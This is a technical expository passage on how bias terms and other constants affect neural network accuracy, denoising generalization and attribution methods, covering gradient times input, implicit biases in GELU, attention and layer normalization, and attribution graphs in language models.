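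Six networks in the survey do not use batch normalization: AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Deleting the biases reduced accuracy by less than 1% in five of the six. The paper is inconsistent about which network had the larger drop. It is CaffeNet in the main text, but the Caffe version of InceptionV1 in the caption of the supplementary figure.

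Accuracy hides part of the effect. In these six networks, the logits without biases were close to a scaled-down copy of the original logits:

(logits without biases) ≈ α · (original logits)

with α always below 1. The top class therefore stays the same, but the network becomes less certain. If the top two logits differ by 4, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 98% against its rival. With α = 0.5 the difference would be 2 and the probability 88%. The biases of these networks therefore do contribute to the output, mostly by making the logits larger.

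A test with brighter and darker images supports the same conclusion. Grabska-Barwińska multiplied the pixel values by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and only VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet tolerated factors of up to 100. As we saw for cones, a large factor has the same effect on the gates as shrinking the biases, so a network that relies little on its biases should tolerate it.

She also removed the biases gradually from the trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50, shrinking them towards zero in small steps while she kept training the other weights on ImageNet so that each network's outputs stayed close to the original's. For ResNet-50 the biases included the normalization layers' stored means and learned constants, β, while the scales stayed fixed. She settled on 200 steps with at least 200 training updates in each, followed by extra training with the biases at zero. VGG-16 recovered all of its performance,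 and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99%. She did not search for the best settings, so better ones might recover the rest for ResNet-50.

From this she concludes that biases play a mostly superficial role in modern image classifiers. The experiment shows only that a bias-free network with nearly the same accuracy exists and that one can reach it from the original. The original ResNet-50 still depends on its biases, so any explanation of its predictions has to account for them.

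### Training without biases from the start

Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers from scratch, each with and without biases, for 100 passes through the data. They report top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest logits. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without biases for each of their datasets. The table puts the two sets of results side by side and adds the relative increase in the number of errors:

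| Experiment | With biases | Without biases | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse: AlexNet, top-5 | 79.21% | 78.54% | 3% |
| Hesse: VGG-16, top-5 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 2% |
| Hesse: ResNet-50 variant, top-5 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 19% |
| Wang: CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 87.0% | 43% |
| Wang: CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 62.8% | 12% |
| Wang: Fashion-MNIST | 94.7% | 94.1% | 11% |

Hesse and colleagues call the accuracy loss from training without biases surprisingly minor, and say that their findings somewhat contradict the argument of Wang and colleagues that biases are important for accuracy. Much of the contradiction disappears if we compare only networks trained without biases. The large drops in *Bias Also Matters*, such as from 90.9% to 71.5%, come from removing the offset from a network trained with biases. Training without biases lowers accuracy by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, which is more than any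 loss Hesse and colleagues found but far less than the 19.4 points lost by removing the offset.

The remaining difference could come from the networks, the data or the measure. Top-5 accuracy doesn't count an error when the correct class falls from first place to fifth. The ResNet-50 variant also uses a special initialization instead of normalization layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of removing the constants of batch normalization. Grabska-Barwińska's gradual removal of those constants is better evidence.

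Hesse and colleagues suspect that a network without biases learns to compensate by some kind of averaging across a layer. A combination of inputs that is nearly constant can replace a bias. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) needs a bias, but if a third input x₃ stays close to 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) gives almost the same output without one.

Some data make it easy for a network to do without biases. Hesse and colleagues also trained a small network on a medical survey to predict whether a person would still be alive ten years later, and removing the biases had almost no effect on its performance. The survey's attributes are one-hot encoded, with one input per category, like the DNA letters earlier, so the inputs for each attribute always sum to 1. A neuron that adds them up outputs 1 for every person, and the next layer can multiply this constant by a weight to reproduce any bias.

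Leaving out biases can also make training less stable. *Flatland* (2026) studies gradient descent with very large steps. With biases removed from the last layer, a convolutional network trained on handwritten letters and a ResNet-34 trained on house numbers both collapsed to outputting zero for every input. Training stops there because the gradient is zero. A VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse, and the paper does not establish which conditions cause the collapse.

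Work on other architectures also finds that biases contribute little. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) replace the weighted sum in each neuron with an operation that favours inputs pointing in the same direction as the weights. They found that biases brought only minor improvements and left them out so that a single input-dependent linear map would account for the whole output. Their best models exceed 80% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. In the small networks of *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025), adding a bias to the second layer had "minimal impact on the overall patterns".

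### Denoising at unfamiliar noise levels

Removing the biases clearly helps in image denoising. A denoiser takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. Each output pixel has its own gradient and offset, so the offset of the whole network is itself an image. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, call this offset the "net bias" and measure its size at different noise levels.

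They first tested DnCNN, a denoising network with 20 convolutional layers, on images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 100. When they trained the network on this whole range, the offset was small and grew only slightly with the noise, so the gradient term did most of the denoising. When they trained it on noise of up to 55 or up to 30, the offset was again small within the training range but grew very rapidly above it, where the network removed much less of the noise than it should have. Three other architectures behaved the same way.

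A single artificial neuron pair illustrates how the offset can grow:

output = ReLU(y − 30) − ReLU(−y − 30)

This function sets values between −30 and 30 to zero and moves all others 30 closer to zero. The offset is 0 inside that band and 30 or −30 outside it. The function suits noise with a standard deviation of 10, because only about 0.3% of pure-noise values fall outside the band. At a standard deviation of 90, about 74% do, so most of the noise gets through. The average size of the offset rises from less than 0.1 to about 22, although the biases have not changed. A network without biases cannot store a fixed threshold such as 30. It can only compare a value with others in the image, such as its neighbours, which also grow with the noise.

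Mohan and colleagues then trained bias-free versions of all four architectures, also removing the additive constants of batch normalization. These versions matched the originals within the training range and kept working at noise levels more than ten times those in the training data. This is stronger evidence that the biases cause the failure than the growth of the offset alone, which might only accompany it. They caution that their observations do not fully explain why the bias-free networks generalize. Removing the biases also did not help a network handle amounts of blur not seen in training.

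Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, trained a denoiser with 0.82 million parameters on noise levels of up to about 64, using batch normalization that rescales without shifting. He tested whether scaling the input by a factor scales the output by the same factor. The relative error was below 0.0001 for every factor he tried, but a single layer without this property would raise it to about 0.9.

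At a noise level of 200, about three times the training maximum, the network still reduced the squared error of the noisy image by a factor of about 18. Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison, so the paper shows only that a modern bias-free denoiser can generalize to noise levels above its training range. The evidence that biases would have prevented this comes from Mohan and colleagues.

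### Does completeness make explanations better?

Grabska-Barwińska used her two versions of ResNet-50 to test whether explanations improve when the attribution scores add up to the output. She evaluated the activation-share maps of both versions with the removal test described in the previous section.

Many of the signed maps were better in the bias-free network, but the best ones, from the top two layers, were not. The improvement was small at the input and grew with depth until those layers. When she ignored the signs, the typical difference between the two versions was zero for the top two layers and for gradient times input. She concluded that completeness has little impact on interpretability.

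VGG-16 adds little to this argument. Deleting the biases hardly changed its activation maps, so completeness could not improve them much. The correlation between the maps before and after deletion was above 0.95 in every layer of VGG-16, while in ResNet-50 it fell to about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer.

A later benchmark, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), points in the other direction. It measures how correctly attributions reflect a network's behaviour. Removing the batch-normalization layers improved the scores, and removing the remaining biases improved them further for almost all methods. The improvement was not specific to gradient times input, so the reason may be that networks without biases are simpler to explain in general, rather than that attribution maps are more accurate when they add up to the output.

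The results of Hesse and colleagues are also hard to attribute to completeness. They hid image regions in order of their scores and measured how well the class logit was preserved when the highest-scoring regions stayed visible. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient times input and integrated gradients both scored 7.38, about twice as high as the plain gradient or random scores. On the ordinary AlexNet, integrated gradients scored 7.57, but they did not report a score for gradient times input. The experiment therefore shows no improvement in integrated gradients from removing the biases, and it can't show whether gradient times input improved.

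*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* added an offset column to gradient times input, which makes the sums exact, and used the result to detect adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool the network). On an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary activations from the next-to-last layer did better in five of the six detectors. Detection is a different task from explanation, though, and the paper makes no claim about the quality of its attributions. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) notes that gradient times input lacks completeness but uses it for all its input visualizations because integrated gradients take more computation.

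Scores that add up to the output can still include more than what the inputs contribute. If a bias-free network builds a constant from some of its inputs, gradient-times-input attributes the constant's effect to those inputs. For example, at (2, 1, 1), the input scores for the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) are 2, 1 and −1. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the −1 comes from the bias, but here it is assigned to x₃, which may be a patch of plain background.

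Denoising is the clearest case where a bias-free network is easier to interpret. Without an offset, each output pixel is exactly a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, with the gradient as the weights. Mohan and colleagues plotted these weights and found that they sum to one, so the network computes a local average. The average covers a larger area when there is more noise and avoids mixing pixels across object edges. The same plot for a network with a large offset would omit part of the computation.

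How much completeness matters for a classifier depends on how people use the scores. A missing offset need not change how the scores rank the regions of an image. But if people read the scores as evidence for each class, leaving out the offset can change which class seems best supported. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, leaving it out lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points. So for at least 19.4% of the test images, the network chose the right class while the summed gradient-times-input scores favoured a wrong one.

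## Smooth activations, layer normalization and language models without biases

Removing every bias makes gradient times input add up to the output only if the network's other operations scale in proportion to their input. Weighted sums and ReLUs do, but language models also use smooth activation functions, multiply activations together and divide each activation vector by its own size. Any of these can create an offset even without bias parameters. The offset at an input x is still f(x) − ∇f(x)·x, but these networks have no linear regions where it stays constant.

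### Smooth activations

GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies z by a gate that rises gradually from 0 to 1:

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Because Φ(z) also changes with z, the slope of GELU is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ(z) is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve at z.

Near any point, a straight line with slope σ′(z) approximates an activation function σ. The intercept of this line is the implicit bias that Srinivas and Fleuret define for smooth activations:

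σ(z) − σ′(z)·z

For a ReLU it is zero, because the output equals the slope times z. For GELU it is −z²·φ(z):

| z | GELU(z) | Slope | Slope times z | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | 0.083 | −0.242 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1.083 | −0.242 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 | 2.170 | −0.216 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 | 3.036 | −0.040 |

The implicit bias reaches −0.294 at z = ±1.41 and almost vanishes for large z, where GELU behaves like a ReLU. At z = −1, the slope times z even has the wrong sign, since it is positive while the output is negative.

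Srinivas and Fleuret extend the full-gradient decomposition to these networks by adding the implicit biases to the list of biases. The share of an implicit bias is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. For example, we can replace the ReLUs in the bias-free version of the four-region network with GELUs:

f = 2·GELU(x₁ + x₂) − GELU(x₁ − x₂)

At (2, 1) the weighted sums are 3 and 1, and the output is 5.15. The scores of 1.88 and 3.11 sum to 4.99, and the implicit biases contribute −0.08 and 0.24, an offset of 0.16 that makes up the difference. At (3, 1) the offset is 0.21. With ReLUs, both points would lie in the same region and the offset would be zero. Here the decomposition still adds up, but the offset is no longer constant across that region.

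Srinivas and Fleuret count whatever the input-gradient term leaves out as an implicit bias. The parts then add up to the output by definition, so the decomposition extends to any differentiable network.

### Products of activations

Some language models multiply two weighted sums of the same activations. A small example is

f = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)

At (2, 1) the output is 3·1 = 3. The gradient is (4, −2), so the gradient-times-input scores are 8 and −2, which sum to 6. The sum is twice the output because the function is homogeneous of degree 2, so the offset is 3 − 6 = −3.

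Meta's open Llama 3 language models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums after applying a smooth activation function called Swish to one of them. In its simplest form, Swish is z·sigmoid(z). If the weighted sums are 2 and 3, and Swish is applied to the 2, the output is 1.76·3 = 5.28, but the gradient-times-input scores sum to 11.83, 2.24 times the output.

Hesse and colleagues showed that if the whole network has degree k, dividing the scores by k corrects them. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, has no single degree, because its skip connections add activations to products of activations. For example, for f = x + x², the score is 1.5 times the output at x = 1 and 1.75 times the output at x = 3.

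Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens (words or parts of words), also multiplies activations. For each token, it takes a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. The weights come from a softmax over matching scores, and each score is the product of two token vectors, one of which is the query.

Suppose two tokens have the values 2 and 0, the query is 1, and each token's matching score is its value times the query. The softmax turns the scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 1.76. Gradient times input assigns 2.18 to the first token, 0 to the second, and 0.42 to the query, for a total of 2.60.

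*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule for centred inputs. The excess is twice the covariance between the matching scores and the token values, multiplied by the derivative of the network's output. Here the covariance is 0.42 and the excess is 0.84. The factor of 2 appears because raising both token vectors by 1% raises each matching score by about 2%.

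### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalization at test time, it computes both numbers from the current input, so it isn't affine. Multiplying the vector by a positive number multiplies its mean and standard deviation by the same number, which leaves the output unchanged. The gradient-times-input scores of the vector's entries therefore sum to zero.

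A function that divides a vector by its length shows the effect:

f = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²)

At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the scores are 0.384 and −0.384. These sum to zero, so the offset equals the whole output.

In practice, the layer adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the scores before the normalization then sum to the following fraction of the scores after it:

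1 − variance/(ε + variance)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this is about 0.001%.

The scores of a transformer's input need not sum to zero, because skip connections carry unnormalized values past each normalization layer. But the sum may be a poor guide to the output. Ali and colleagues compared the two for a transformer trained on movie reviews and another trained on handwritten digits divided into patches. For the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output.

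### Holding the multipliers fixed

GELU, attention and layer normalization multiply a number or vector by a gate, attention weights and a scale, respectively, all of which depend on the input. We can remove the offset these operations create by computing the multipliers as usual but treating them as constants when we differentiate.

For GELU, holding Φ(z) fixed makes the slope Φ(z), so the slope times the input is z·Φ(z), which is the output. In the two-neuron GELU network at (2, 1), the scores become 2.31 and 2.84, which sum to the output of 5.15. In the normalization example, holding the length at 5 gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output of 0.6. In a ReLU network, the method doesn't change the scores, because the gates are already constant near the input.

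Ali and colleagues apply this to attention weights and normalization scales. They derive it as two relevance-propagation rules, but implement it by using a "detach" command to stop the gradient at two places in the code and then computing ordinary gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the matching rule for activation functions, called the identity rule. It passes a neuron's relevance through the activation function unchanged. For GELU, this is the same as holding Φ(z) fixed. Early relevance-propagation code for transformers did not apply the identity rule in the MLPs, the fully connected layers between the attention layers.

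Ali and colleagues tested their rules by starting with an empty input and adding words, image patches or parts of a molecule in order of their scores, highest first. A good ranking quickly raises the probability of the correct class. The table shows the area under this curve for five of their nine datasets, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Random order | Gradient times input | Attention weights fixed | Scales fixed | Both fixed |
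|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.324 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

Fixing both was best on all nine datasets, and most of the improvement came from the normalization scales. But on the digits, the ordinary scores ranked the patches almost as well as the corrected ones, even though their sum was further from the output there than on any other dataset. Scores can therefore rank inputs well without adding up to the output.

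The corrected scores came much closer to the output but did not match it exactly. Ali and colleagues think the remaining difference probably comes from the biases of the linear layers. Smooth activations would add to it, because the correction left the gradient through all other layers unchanged.

Some uses of these rules do not need the scores to add up to the output. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) ranks the inputs of a forecasting model by multiplying the input by a gradient computed with modified rules for activations, attention and normalization, then averaging the absolute values over many examples. Taking absolute values discards the signs that the sum depends on.

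### What the fixed multipliers hide

The corrected scores break down the output at one input, but they can give the wrong picture of how it would change. At z = −1, the fixed gate of GELU is 0.159, which would predict a rise in the output as z increases, but the true slope is −0.083, and raising z to −0.9 lowers the output from −0.159 to −0.166. In the normalization example, x₂ gets a score of 0, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.51.

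In a ReLU network, ordinary gradients describe both how the output is composed and how it responds to small changes. In a smooth network, we have to choose which of the two to describe.

Products add another choice, because either factor can serve as the multiplier. For f = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1):

| Factor held fixed | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 6 | −3 | 3 |
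| x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither, with the scores halved | 4 | −1 | 3 |

All three rows sum to the output, but they disagree about the sign of x₂'s contribution. The last row equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. For attention, the convention is to hold the weights fixed, so the query gets no score. In the attention example, the token with value 2 then gets the whole output of 1.76, although the query helped determine its weight.

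### Language models without biases

Once the multipliers are fixed, only bias parameters can still create an offset, and many open language models have none in their linear layers. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses this to write a model's computation for a given text as a sum with one matrix per token:

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

Each x is the embedding of a token, the list of numbers that represents it, and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The matrices are derivatives of y with the gates, normalization scales and attention weights held fixed. An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token text takes about ten seconds on a graphics processor.

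Golden tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, and also reports results for Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. In double precision, the relative error of the reconstructed vector was below 10⁻¹³. The vector computed with ordinary derivatives was not close to the output. The method requires linear layers without biases. For a model with biases, the sum would also need to include the biases' contributions, computed with the same fixed multipliers.

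The tiny error shows that the code holds the right things fixed, but it says little about whether the matrices explain the prediction. For any function and any nonzero input x with output y, the matrix

y·xᵀ / (x·x)

turns x into y exactly, and it contains no information about how the network computed y.

As evidence that the matrices are meaningful, Golden translated their dominant directions into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", these included "bridge", "highway" and "exit", as well as the predicted word "only" in Qwen 3 14B. He also took a matrix from the middle of a model for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied it to other texts. A model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He calls these pilot results and shows three examples, one mentioning a "Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

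The matrices are valid only for the exact text they were computed from. Golden calls the model "pointwise" linear, in contrast to piecewise linear ReLU networks, and notes that the matrices are extremely different even for nearby inputs. He considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. However, replacing one word with another is a large step between embeddings, so the matrices do not show how the prediction would change if the text were different.

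### Constants in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs use fixed multipliers to trace how a language model reaches an answer. The method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph has nodes for the tokens, the active features, the output logits, and the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's. Each edge measures how much one node contributes directly to another.

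In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), an edge is the source's output vector multiplied by the gradient of the target, with the attention weights and scales held fixed. This is gradient times input applied between internal nodes, so constants again keep the attributions from adding up to the target's value. The paper describes each feature's activation as linear in the earlier nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds similar graphs for diffusion models (networks that generate data by removing noise), points out that the relation is affine, because the attention layers have biases and the transcoders add their own. Transcoders can therefore introduce biases even if the original model has none.

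*DifFRACT* combines these constants with the transcoder errors into a single "effective bias" for each target feature. Suppose that tokens contribute 0.9 to a feature, earlier features 1.4 and transcoder errors 0.3, and that the constants sum to −0.8. The edges from the nodes sum to 2.6, but the feature's activation is 1.8 because of the constants. The effective bias is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, and adding it to the contributions from tokens and earlier features gives exactly 1.8. However, a reader can no longer separate the model's constants from what the transcoders failed to reproduce.

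Attribution graphs for language models usually include errors but not constants. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* both use tokens, features and errors as sources and have no node for biases. The weights of the edges into a feature therefore sum to its activation minus any constants.

Other steps also prevent the published edges from adding up. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces only the 7,500 most influential features, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes edges below a threshold to keep the graph readable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) leaves the source feature's activation out of its definition of an edge, at least in the printed formula, so its edges are more like sensitivities than contributions.

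These graphs also treat the attention weights as given, so they show what a token contributed but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains the attention weights through interactions between features and adds the result to the graph.
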